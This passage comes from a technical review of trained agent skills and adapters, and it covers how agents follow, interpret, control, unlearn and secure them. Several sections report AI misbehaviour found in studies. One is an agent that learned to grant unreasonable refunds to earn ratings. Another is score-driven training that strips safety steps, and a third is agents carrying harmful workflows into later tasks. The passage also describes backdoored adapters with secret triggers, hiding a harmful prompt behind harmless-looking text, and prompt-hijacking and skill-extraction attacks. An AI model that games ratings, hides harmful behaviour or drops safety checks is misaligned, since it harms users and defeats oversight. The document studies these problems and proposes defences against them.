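*Skill Following* (2026) separates finding a skill from using it. Annotators label each run as appropriate adherence, ignored, misapplied, format failure or unclear. Human annotators put the rate of appropriate adherence at 9.3%, and a GPT model put it at 10.0%. Disobedience doesn't fully explain these low rates, because the agent found skills by keyword search, which can return skills that don't fit the task.

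Turning a written procedure into a program can make the agent follow it. By the measure used in *SIGIL* (2026), four models followed between 26.2% and 54.0% of what SKILL.md files prescribed. After Claude Opus 5 helped convert the skills into programs that control the agent's steps, all four followed 100%. The reviewer then has to check that the program matches the document.

### Tracing rules to actions

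Zhou and colleagues developed bipartite attribution (BiPA) to connect what a skill contains with what the agent does. For each attempt, BiPA draws a graph that links every turn to the texts the agent read and the tools it called in that turn. They also sorted the rules that training had added into eight categories, based on the kind of action each rule calls for. A second coder's labels mostly matched theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance).

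Of the 337 rules added to DeepSeek's nine trained skills, 18 required the agent to make one call at a time. Their effect was clearest on AutomationBench, where a "write" is a call that changes something, such as a customer record, and a "read" only looks something up. With the hand-written starting skill, 56% of writes shared a turn with another write, compared with at most 0.3% with each of the three trained skills. The share of reads made together with other reads changed by no more than 3.1 percentage points, so the agent had changed the specific behaviour the rules describe.

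GPT-6-Luna showed the same pattern after training from the three-word seed. Both resulting AutomationBench skills instruct the agent to make changes one at a time and read the records back afterwards. The share of writes made in the same turn as another write fell from 58.7% to 4.3% with one skill and 1.5% with the other. The share of attempts in which the agent looked something up after its last write rose from 53.8% to more than 97%.

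The rule about separate writes makes sense on this benchmark because every write loads, changes and saves the whole simulated world, so two simultaneous writes can overwrite each other. In a company that keeps email and customer records in separate systems, the rule might only add turns and cost. GEPA's skill includes the reason for the rule, that concurrent writes "can silently overwrite one another", which helps a reader decide whether to keep it.

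Each trained skill changed several rules at once, so a match between a rule and a behaviour does not prove that the rule caused it. Zhou and colleagues suggest rewriting one rule at a time and rerunning the agent, but they have not done this. For writes, the match is so close that another cause seems unlikely. A vaguer rule, such as a rule to check thoroughly, would be much harder to connect to particular actions.

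### Can a reader predict the results?

A trained skill can contain clear, sensible advice and still not help. The skill that SkillAdam trained for DeepSeek on Terminal-Bench differs from the starting skill by four added lines and two removed ones. It includes a warning that the agent's own test cases may differ from the grader's, and instructions to check every stated requirement and try inputs designed to break the solution. With the trained skill, the agent succeeded in 37 of 54 test attempts, compared with 41 with the starting skill, and used 37% more input tokens. A difference of four attempts is too small to show that the advice did harm, but there was no clear improvement.

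Piao and colleagues tested how well a language model can predict a skill's test score from its text alone. Their judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, rated each finished skill from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The most heavily weighted, at 30% of the total, was whether the skill describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes details of particular tasks. The others were whether the skill states when its rules apply, whether an agent can act on them, whether it plans for failures without imposing harmful general rules, and whether it is clear and short.

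Each of the six benchmarks had seven skills, counting GSO's guide for writing skills, which makes 21 pairs per benchmark and 126 in all. The skill with the higher rating also had the higher test score in 108 pairs (86%). Another ten pairs tied on the test, so the judge's ratings disagreed with the results in only eight.

The judge's agreement with the test differed greatly between benchmarks. On SpreadsheetBench, they agreed in 13 of 21 pairs. Six of those 13 pairs included GSO's guide, which had both the highest rating and the highest test score. Among the other six skills, 14 pairs had different test scores, and the judge agreed with the test in seven of them, no better than chance. It marked down SkillOpt's skill for being long and repetitive, although that skill had the best test score of the six.

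On the other five benchmarks, the judge's ratings matched the order of the test scores in 95 of the 96 pairs whose scores differed. This agreement is surprisingly high, because in at least 19 of those pairs the scores differed by a single task, and repeating the test could easily reverse the order. Part of the reason may be that Piao and colleagues had already looked for patterns in skills that transferred badly, and the judge's questions are about those patterns. The judge also rated the skills after all the runs had finished. A stricter test would fix the questions first and then apply them to new skills.

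The judge did much worse on single edits. For each of 45 edits, it estimated the chance that the edit would fix a validation task and the chance that it would break one. Piao and colleagues combined the two estimates as

$$u_J = p_J(\text{fix}) - 2\,p_J(\text{break})$$

and compared the result with the actual change in test score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.39 for 21 edits on SpreadsheetBench and about zero for 24 edits on the R programming tasks. With only 21 edits, a 95% interval around 0.39 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. The judge also expected both of the R edits described earlier to do harm, although the general file checks had helped.

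Some of this weakness comes from noise in the scores being predicted. One task is worth 2.5 points on these test sets, so chance can hide the effect of a small edit from any reader. Reading is still useful for finding a hard-coded column name or output file that should depend on the task, but only a test run can show whether an edit helps.

### Translating vectors into words

Trained numbers are harder to read than text, and the obvious way to translate them into words has a known flaw. Before agent skills became common, researchers trained "continuous prompts", which are lists of vectors placed before a model's input where words would normally go. A person can read such a prompt by replacing each vector with the word whose embedding matches it best. The same method would work on a tool token.

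Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the resulting text can have nothing to do with what the prompt does. They trained prompts to solve a task while staying close to an unrelated text of their choice. If $p$ is the prompt, $E(w)$ the embeddings of the chosen text $w$, and $L$ its length in tokens, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L}'(p) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p) + \gamma\, \frac{\lVert p - E(w) \rVert^2}{L}$$

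where $\gamma$ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the text. They used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, some of which were instructions for other tasks. On film reviews, the prompts classified sentiment with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for prompts trained without the extra term. Their translations overlapped with the unrelated texts by 98%. Across most of the tasks, the overlap was at least 94% and accuracy fell by no more than 2% in relative terms.

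The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues shows that a plausible translation does not prove what a continuous prompt does, and that someone could hide a harmful prompt behind harmless text. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. The researchers built these prompts to mislead, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces false descriptions. Ordinary continuous prompts usually translate into words that seem irrelevant.

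### What clusters of adapters show

*LatentSkill* looks for meaning in whole adapters by measuring how similar they are. If $a$ and $b$ are two adapters written out as lists of numbers, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. *LatentSkill* compared the adapters for eight skills, five for household tasks and three for search. The average similarity was 0.982 within a group and 0.910 between groups, and a two-dimensional map of the adapters showed two separate clusters. Skills for code, finance and writing, collected from public repositories, also grouped by subject.

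The clusters show that the hypernetwork turns documents about similar subjects into similar weights. This could be due to shared vocabulary alone, since words like "fridge" appear in household skills and words like "query" in search skills. Eight skills are also a small sample for drawing conclusions about how weights represent procedures in general.

An adapter's cluster shows the subject of a skill but none of its rules. Two spreadsheet skills with the rules "write the numbers, not formulas" and "write formulas, not the numbers" share nearly all their words, so their adapters would probably be close together, even though agents using them should do opposite things. Similarity between clusters was also high, which fits the earlier finding that adapters made from the wrong document often work nearly as well as those made from the right one. After training on agent trajectories, the two clusters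 moved about 21% closer together, perhaps because the adapters had learned more shared behavior.

Weights alone also leave out the input. As *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) explains, what an adapter adds inside a layer depends on the numbers $x$ arriving there:

$$h_\Delta = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A x$$

The small adapter from the earlier example has $B = (1, 0, 2)$ as a column, $A = (0.5, 0, -1)$ as a row and $\alpha/r = 1$. It adds $(1, 0, 2)$ for the input $(2, 5, 0)$, where $Ax$ is 1, and nothing for the input $(2, 5, 1)$, where $Ax$ is 0. A real adapter has many such matrices, and a map of clusters does not show which inputs activate them.

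### Asking the model to recite its skill

Adapters from a hypernetwork offer a more direct way to recover the text. In the first stage of *LatentSkill*'s training, the model has to reproduce each document from its adapter. The owner of a finished adapter could prompt the model in a similar way and compare its answer with the original SKILL.md. If a rule is missing from the answer, the conversion may have lost it.

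Such a comparison would be a rough check, since much of the content was missing or wrong in the reconstructions from *Parametric Skills*. If the answer omits a rule, the adapter may lack it, or the model may have failed to recite it. A model can also recite a rule it does not follow. An adapter trained directly on an agent's runs may have no source document for the model to recite.

Training adapters to reproduce their documents also weakens *LatentSkill*'s claim that adapters expose skills less than prompts do. No one can copy a document from the prompt once it has been removed, but an outsider who can talk to the agent might get the model to recite some of it.

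*LatentSkill* includes an attack that tries to extract the skill, but it reports how well the agent performed its tasks during the attack, not how much of the skill's text it revealed. On ALFWorld's seen tasks, the attack lowered the score by 4.3 points both with the skill in the prompt and with the adapter. The second stage of training may have weakened the model's ability to recite the skill documents, and comparing its answers with those documents could settle this.

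### Training a model to describe its own changes

A model can also learn to explain an adapter whose source nobody has. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small adapters, each with a hidden topic. One of them made the model bring up the NBA, but only when a message began with a secret code. They then trained a further adapter $A$ to make the changed model name its topic. If $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ one of the $n$ training adapters, $q$ the question "What topic were you trained on?" and $y_i$ the correct answer, the loss was

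$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P\big(y_i \mid q;\ M + \Delta_i + A\big)$$

On 100 adapters kept out of training, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic. Asking the changed model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method still scored 4.66 and 4.58 when an invisible character replaced the secret code, so it had not just learned to recognise one kind of trigger.

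In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained adapters on sets of news stories and taught the model to state the headline behind each set. This also worked well, but an adapter trained to explain one kind of change was essentially useless for the other. Each experiment also used a single fixed question with a short answer. A skill for spreadsheets contains many rules, conditions and exceptions, so a reviewer would learn little more from a one-line answer such as "spreadsheets" than from a cluster.

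Extending the method to agent skills would require thousands of adapters with known rules. A hypernetwork could produce these from public skill documents with little compute, but a model trained on them might learn to repeat the document instead of describing what the adapter makes the agent do. Its answers would need checking against the agent's behaviour, which can reveal things that are hard to find in the weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a model flagged none of 48 adapters with hidden triggers when given a one-page summary of their weights, but flagged 41 when given a comparison of outputs. The test covered only one summary format and two kinds of adapter, so a better summary of the weights might reveal more.

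## Can a trained skill be limited, removed and kept safe?

A reviewer who finds a harmful rule in a trained skill needs some way to act on it. Control over a skill consists of four abilities: limiting its effect, combining it with other skills, withdrawing it, and knowing where it came from. How much control people have depends on the skill's form:

| Form | Limit | Combine | Withdraw | Know the origin |
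|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or code | Edit or delete one rule | Load several files, which may conflict | Delete the file or restore an old version | Edit history |
| Tool token | Block the token in the harness | Add more tokens | Delete the vector | Training records |
| Adapter | Scale the whole adapter | Add adapters, with mixed results | Unload it | Source document, if there is one |
| Model weights | Instructions or further training | Train on several skills | Retrain, unlearn or return to an older model | Training records |

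Text and code allow the finest control, while control over adapters and model weights depends on techniques that work only in part.

### Scaling an adapter

An operator can weaken or strengthen an adapter without unloading it by changing its coefficient α. *LatentSkill* tested nine values of α on ALFWorld, from 0 (no adapter) to 1.2. In familiar rooms, success rose from 43.6% at 0 to 74.3% at 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. In new rooms, it rose from 47.0% at 0 to 70.9% at 0.5, then fell to 8.2% at 1.2. At 1.2, roughly double the best setting, the agent did far worse than with no adapter. The 74.3% is also the paper's headline score for familiar rooms, and it may be partly inflated by choosing the best of nine settings.

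The best value differed between kinds of task. With 0.6 for every task in new rooms, the agent solved five fewer of the 23 heating tasks, four fewer of the 31 cleaning tasks and three fewer of the 17 two-object tasks than with the best value for each kind. The true difference is probably smaller, because the best values were chosen using the same test tasks.

α is a blunt safety control because it scales every rule in the skill together. The experiment measured only task success, so it is unknown whether an agent at a lower α ignores some rules completely or follows all of them less reliably.

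Adapters were harder to override from the prompt than skills written there. When *LatentSkill* added text meant to hijack the agent's instructions, success in familiar rooms fell from 52.9% to 8.6% with the skill in the prompt, and from 74.3% to 38.6% with the adapter. This helps against attackers, but it might make it harder for an operator to correct an adapter's behaviour with a written instruction. *LatentSkill* did not test that possibility.

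### Adding adapters together

The simplest way to combine two adapters $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ is to add them, each with its own coefficient:

$$\Delta = \alpha_1 \Delta_1 + \alpha_2 \Delta_2$$

This can go wrong when the source documents overlap. The household skills in *LatentSkill* share general advice and a list of common mistakes. If each adapter is roughly the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, then

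$$\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 \approx 2\,\Delta_{\text{shared}} + \Delta_{\text{own},1} + \Delta_{\text{own},2}$$

and the shared advice acts at double strength. Component merging avoids this by converting each section of the documents separately and adding the shared sections only once.

*LatentSkill* combined a skill for examining objects under a lamp with one for moving objects, and tested the result on 31 lamp tasks:

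| Adapter | Solved in familiar rooms (of 13) | Solved in new rooms (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp skill only | 8 | 13 |
| Moving skill only | 8 | 11 |
| Both adapters added | 9 | 11 |
| Both texts merged, then converted | 8 | 11 |
| Component merging | 11 | 14 |

Plain addition solved one task fewer than the lamp skill alone, while component merging solved four more and still solved every task the lamp skill had. If component merging and the lamp skill alone were equally good, four changed results would all favor the same one by chance one time in eight, so the evidence for component merging is weak. The experiment also tested only one pair of skills, and it included no moving tasks, so it does not show whether the merged adapter kept both abilities.

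### Removing a skill from the model's own weights

A developer cannot delete or unload an internalised skill as they would a file. They can return to a copy of the model from before the training, which also discards everything the model has learned since, or retrain it without the skill. Unlearning, which takes less compute than retraining, changes the weights to remove one ability while keeping the rest. Most of the evidence on unlearning concerns dangerous knowledge rather than agent skills.

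Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, describe a recent method called LOCUS, which has three steps:

1. It swaps internal activations between matched harmful and harmless questions to find the parts of the model that matter most for the unwanted ability.
2. It finds the directions in which the inputs to those parts differ, and removes the directions that general abilities do not need.
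3. It trains the same parts to forget what remains, while avoiding changes that would harm general abilities.

For a weight matrix $W$, the second step is

$$W' = W\,(I - \lambda\, Q Q^{\top})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the columns of $Q$ are the directions to remove and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of them to remove. For example, if an input is $(3, 4)$ and the unwanted direction is $(1, 0)$, then $\lambda = 1$ has the same effect as changing the input to $(0, 4)$.

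The test used multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. A simpler method that changes the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so after LOCUS the model still had more than a third of its original advantage over guessing.

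The removal is not permanent either. Das and Roy found that LOCUS slowed recovery, but enough further training still brought back part of the ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can undo unlearning, and cites tests in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what a model had supposedly forgotten. A developer who removes a skill and then keeps training the agent could restore the skill by accident.

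Another approach is to block the skill instead of erasing it. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) describes a method that needs no training. It detects from a model's activations when a request calls for an unwanted skill, such as solving mathematics problems, and has the model abstain. This lowered performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% in relative terms, and in most tests other abilities fell by less than 10%. But the skill remains in the weights, so whoever runs the model can remove the block.

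Agents can also use tools to get around unlearning, which chatbots without tools cannot do. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) shows that a model that can no longer recall an answer may find it again once it has tools. An agent that has unlearned a procedure could likewise load a document that describes it. None of these studies tested unlearning on a multi-step procedure like those SKILL0 trains into a model, so it is unknown how cleanly such a procedure could be removed.

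### Why a task score can remove a safety step

People can only withdraw a skill once they know it is unsafe, and a skill can become unsafe without an attacker. For example, a hypothetical skill for tidying shared folders contains the line "ask the owner before deleting a file". In three of 40 validation tasks, no owner replies and the agent runs out of time. Removing the line raises the score from 30 tasks to 33, so the change passes the validation gate. The score does not fall if the agent later deletes a file that somebody needed.

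A safety step can also disappear when it costs nothing. An optimiser model that sees only task results has no reason to keep such a line when it shortens or rewrites the document. A gate that protects the step needs a second condition. If $J$ is the share of tasks solved and $H$ the share of safety tests in which the agent causes harm, a new version $\tilde{s}$ should replace the current skill $s$ only if

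$$J(\tilde{s}) > J(s) \quad \text{and} \quad H(\tilde{s}) \le H(s)$$

Most of the training methods described so far have no equivalent of $H$.

### Agents that become less safe as they learn

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word misevolution for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They found it in four parts of an agent:

- Model weights. Models that trained on problems they had written themselves became less safe in every case tested. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing sites.
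- Memory. A coding agent wrote down strategies during three rounds of ordinary software repair. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%.
- Tools. Across eight models, agents created and reused tools in an unsafe way in 65.5% of test cases on average.
- Workflow. A search procedure rearranged several model calls to do better on programming problems. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the new workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed.

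The change can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It came to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings, and its rate of unsafe actions jumped.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. Longer prompts alone could make a model less careful, so the researchers also tested adding the same amount of text to the ordinary instructions. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks with neither addition, 38% with the extra text and 51% with the notes, so the content of the notes caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "execution bias", since the notes describe how to complete tasks and not when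 to stop. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory tests by Shao and colleagues with 11 newer models. Each of the 40 cases gave the agent a list of past actions with their ratings, then a new request for which the best-rated action was wrong. The table averages the share of unsafe responses over the 11 models, in percent:

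| Condition | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory | 81 | 89 | 64 | 32 |
| Memory and a safety reminder | 54 | 80 | 55 | 24 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any condition, so the effect is not inevitable. A reminder in the prompt helped the other models unevenly. It lowered GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. The researchers deliberately put a tempting shortcut in the memories, so these rates measure how models react to such a shortcut, not how often one arises in ordinary work.

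In one experiment, safety seemed to improve with experience. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. Between one and six fewer attacks succeeded on each model than before, probably because many popular posts on Moltbook discussed security.

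### How an unsafe success becomes a skill

The memory studies used notes and past trajectories. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead studied skill documents, including ones written by SkillOpt and EvoSkill. They tested whether harm that an agent causes in one task can return in a later, harmless task through a saved skill.

Their benchmark has 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. In nine of the tasks, the user's request includes something harmful, such as setting up a routine that also sends private settings files to an outside address. Another nine are similar but harmless. The two kinds alternate in blocks of three, and after each block a training method updates the agent's skills. Everything else, including files and chat history, is erased after every task. The episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session, where the agent has only the finished skills.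 Without learned skills, the agent causes almost no harm on these same tasks, so any substantial harm must come from the skills.

Mao and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with five training methods each, and also ran Hermes with its built-in method, for 21 combinations. All used the model MiniMax-M2.7. Language models judged whether each skill was unsafe and whether each run caused harm. The verdicts of a second judge model, used as a check, matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 93.6% of 450 runs.

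All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills. In 19 of them, the agent loaded an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it caused harm there. Harm rates varied greatly between training methods. With EvoSkill, the agent caused harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of new-session tasks, depending on the harness, and with AutoSkill in 14.7% to 29.3%. Some of the 15 combinations had very low rates. On OpenClaw, skills from the SkillsVote method led to harm in two of 75 tasks, compared with one of 75 when the agent had no learned skills.

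SkillOpt loads a single document into every task. Some versions of that document were unsafe, but SkillOpt's skills caused no harm in the new session with any harness. On OpenClaw, no task in the new session loaded an unsafe version, presumably because later updates had replaced the unsafe text.

Learning raised agents' success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, and it raised the share of malicious requests they carried out in 17. A developer who compared the methods only by success on harmless tasks would miss the increase in harmful behavior.

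Part of the reason is that, for the methods that use a score, carrying out a malicious request counted as success and refusing it counted as failure, as in a system that checks only whether users got what they asked for. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treated refusals as problems to fix. SkillOpt's validation gate could accept an edit because it helped the agent complete a harmful request. But AutoSkill uses no score and still carried harmful behavior forward, so saving a whole workflow, including its unsafe step, can be enough to cause the problem.

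Just three malicious tasks caused most of the increase in harm seen after nine. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, harm in the new session averaged 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update did not remove the unsafe step.

When Mao and colleagues replaced all the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm across the combinations fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience alone reduces safety. Zhao and colleagues tested how agents respond to harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues counted harm that agents caused while doing harmless tasks.

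### Which defences helped

Mao and colleagues also propose a defence called SafeEvolve. For each skill proposed during training, a critic model reads the skill and its history and marks unsafe passages. Another model may then delete or narrow those passages, but can't add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that have appeared in too many harmful runs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the repaired skill still works on a few harmless tasks.

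They compared these defences on OpenClaw, using skills from EvoSkill and AutoSkill. Figures are percentages of 150 new-session tasks:

| Defence | Loaded an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SafeEvolve's controls, guided only by task success | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw (rule-based security checks) | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills, plugins and a monitor) | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
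| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

All of the defences reduced harm considerably. SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it beat SecureClaw by only one task, and the agent completed 29 more tasks with SecureClaw. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage was that the agent loaded far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter if something else later triggered them. None of the defences did much about malicious requests themselves. During learning, the agent carried out 70.4% of these requests with no defence and 66.0% with SafeEvolve.

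A different method with the same name, *SafeEvolve* (2026), trains a model and a skill library together for both safety and task success. Its agent complied with more harmful requests when it gave no priority to recently learned skills, so an agent can evidently learn skills that make it safer.

### Skills and adapters from strangers

Most users will install skills that someone else trained. A skill document or script can contain harmful instructions among useful ones, and an adapter can behave normally until a particular input appears. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker with no access to anyone's training process can still publish a malicious adapter for others to download. Their experiments also confirm that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a shared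 adapter can be unsafe by accident.

Agents are poor at screening code for themselves. Liu and colleagues gave agents running on 11 models a set of 371 public code projects with hidden malicious parts, and the agents accepted between 82% and 95% of them, depending on the model. A safety reminder lowered the acceptance rate from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made almost no difference for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS.

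For adapters, one option is to inspect the weights without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, rely on the observation that a hidden trigger tends to concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. A matrix of rank $r$ has $r$ singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$, which give the strength of the change in each direction. One of their measures is the share of the strongest:

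$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j}$$

$E$ is 0.8 for strengths of 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 for strengths of 4, 3 and 3. They compute five such measures for each of four matrices in one layer and train a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

The classifier correctly sorted all 50 harmless and all 50 poisoned test adapters for each of three small models. It did much better than the language model that flagged none of 48 adapters from a summary of their weights, although the tests used different adapters. With only 50 harmless adapters tested per model, the classifier's false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 600 false alarms in a collection of 10,000.

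The perfect score also comes from a narrow test, in which the poisoned adapters used only two kinds of trigger and none were designed to evade this detector. Each new family of models needs its own labelled examples, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 per family. Because the method is designed to detect hidden triggers, there is no reason to expect it to catch an adapter that has learned to skip a safety step on every task.

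### Checks for each form

Safety tests work for every form of skill because they measure the agent's behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of situations before accepting a change. If the new version uses more powerful tools, skips a required confirmation or refuses less often, it should go to review even when task success is unchanged. This comparison is the main check available for an adapter or an internalised skill.

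An average score can hide losses in this comparison. *SAGE* (2026) shows that a standard validation gate accepts edits that break tasks the agent had already mastered, as long as the average rises. Its own gate compares the two versions task by task. Doing the same with safety tests would reveal whether the agent had stopped refusing a request it used to refuse. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) also tests skills in combination, because skills that are harmless separately can conflict when an agent loads both.

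If an agent causes no harm in $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of harm is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 tests without harm, several times the size of most validation sets in this field. A developer could run a small set of safety tests at every update and the full set before release.

People can also review each edit to a skill written as text or code. Deletions deserve as much attention as additions, because a missing safety step is easy to overlook. With a generated adapter, people can review changes to the source document and then test the adapter built from it. With an internalised skill, they can review the training runs, but there are too many to check them all.

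A digital signature can show who approved a skill and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the skill is safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a system that admits only signed skills. According to the paper, the system depends on signatures that attackers can't forge, and it does not repair skills that an agent has already derived from a bad one. A signature for an adapter should also cover its source document and the exact model it was made for.

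The harness can also limit what the agent can do, whatever form its skills take. If it blocks outgoing connections, a learned habit of sending files to an outside address fails, whether the habit comes from a SKILL.md or the model's weights. But permissions can't prevent misuse of an action the job requires. An agent that handles refunds has to be able to issue them, so the harness would also need a cap on the amount or a person's approval for larger ones.
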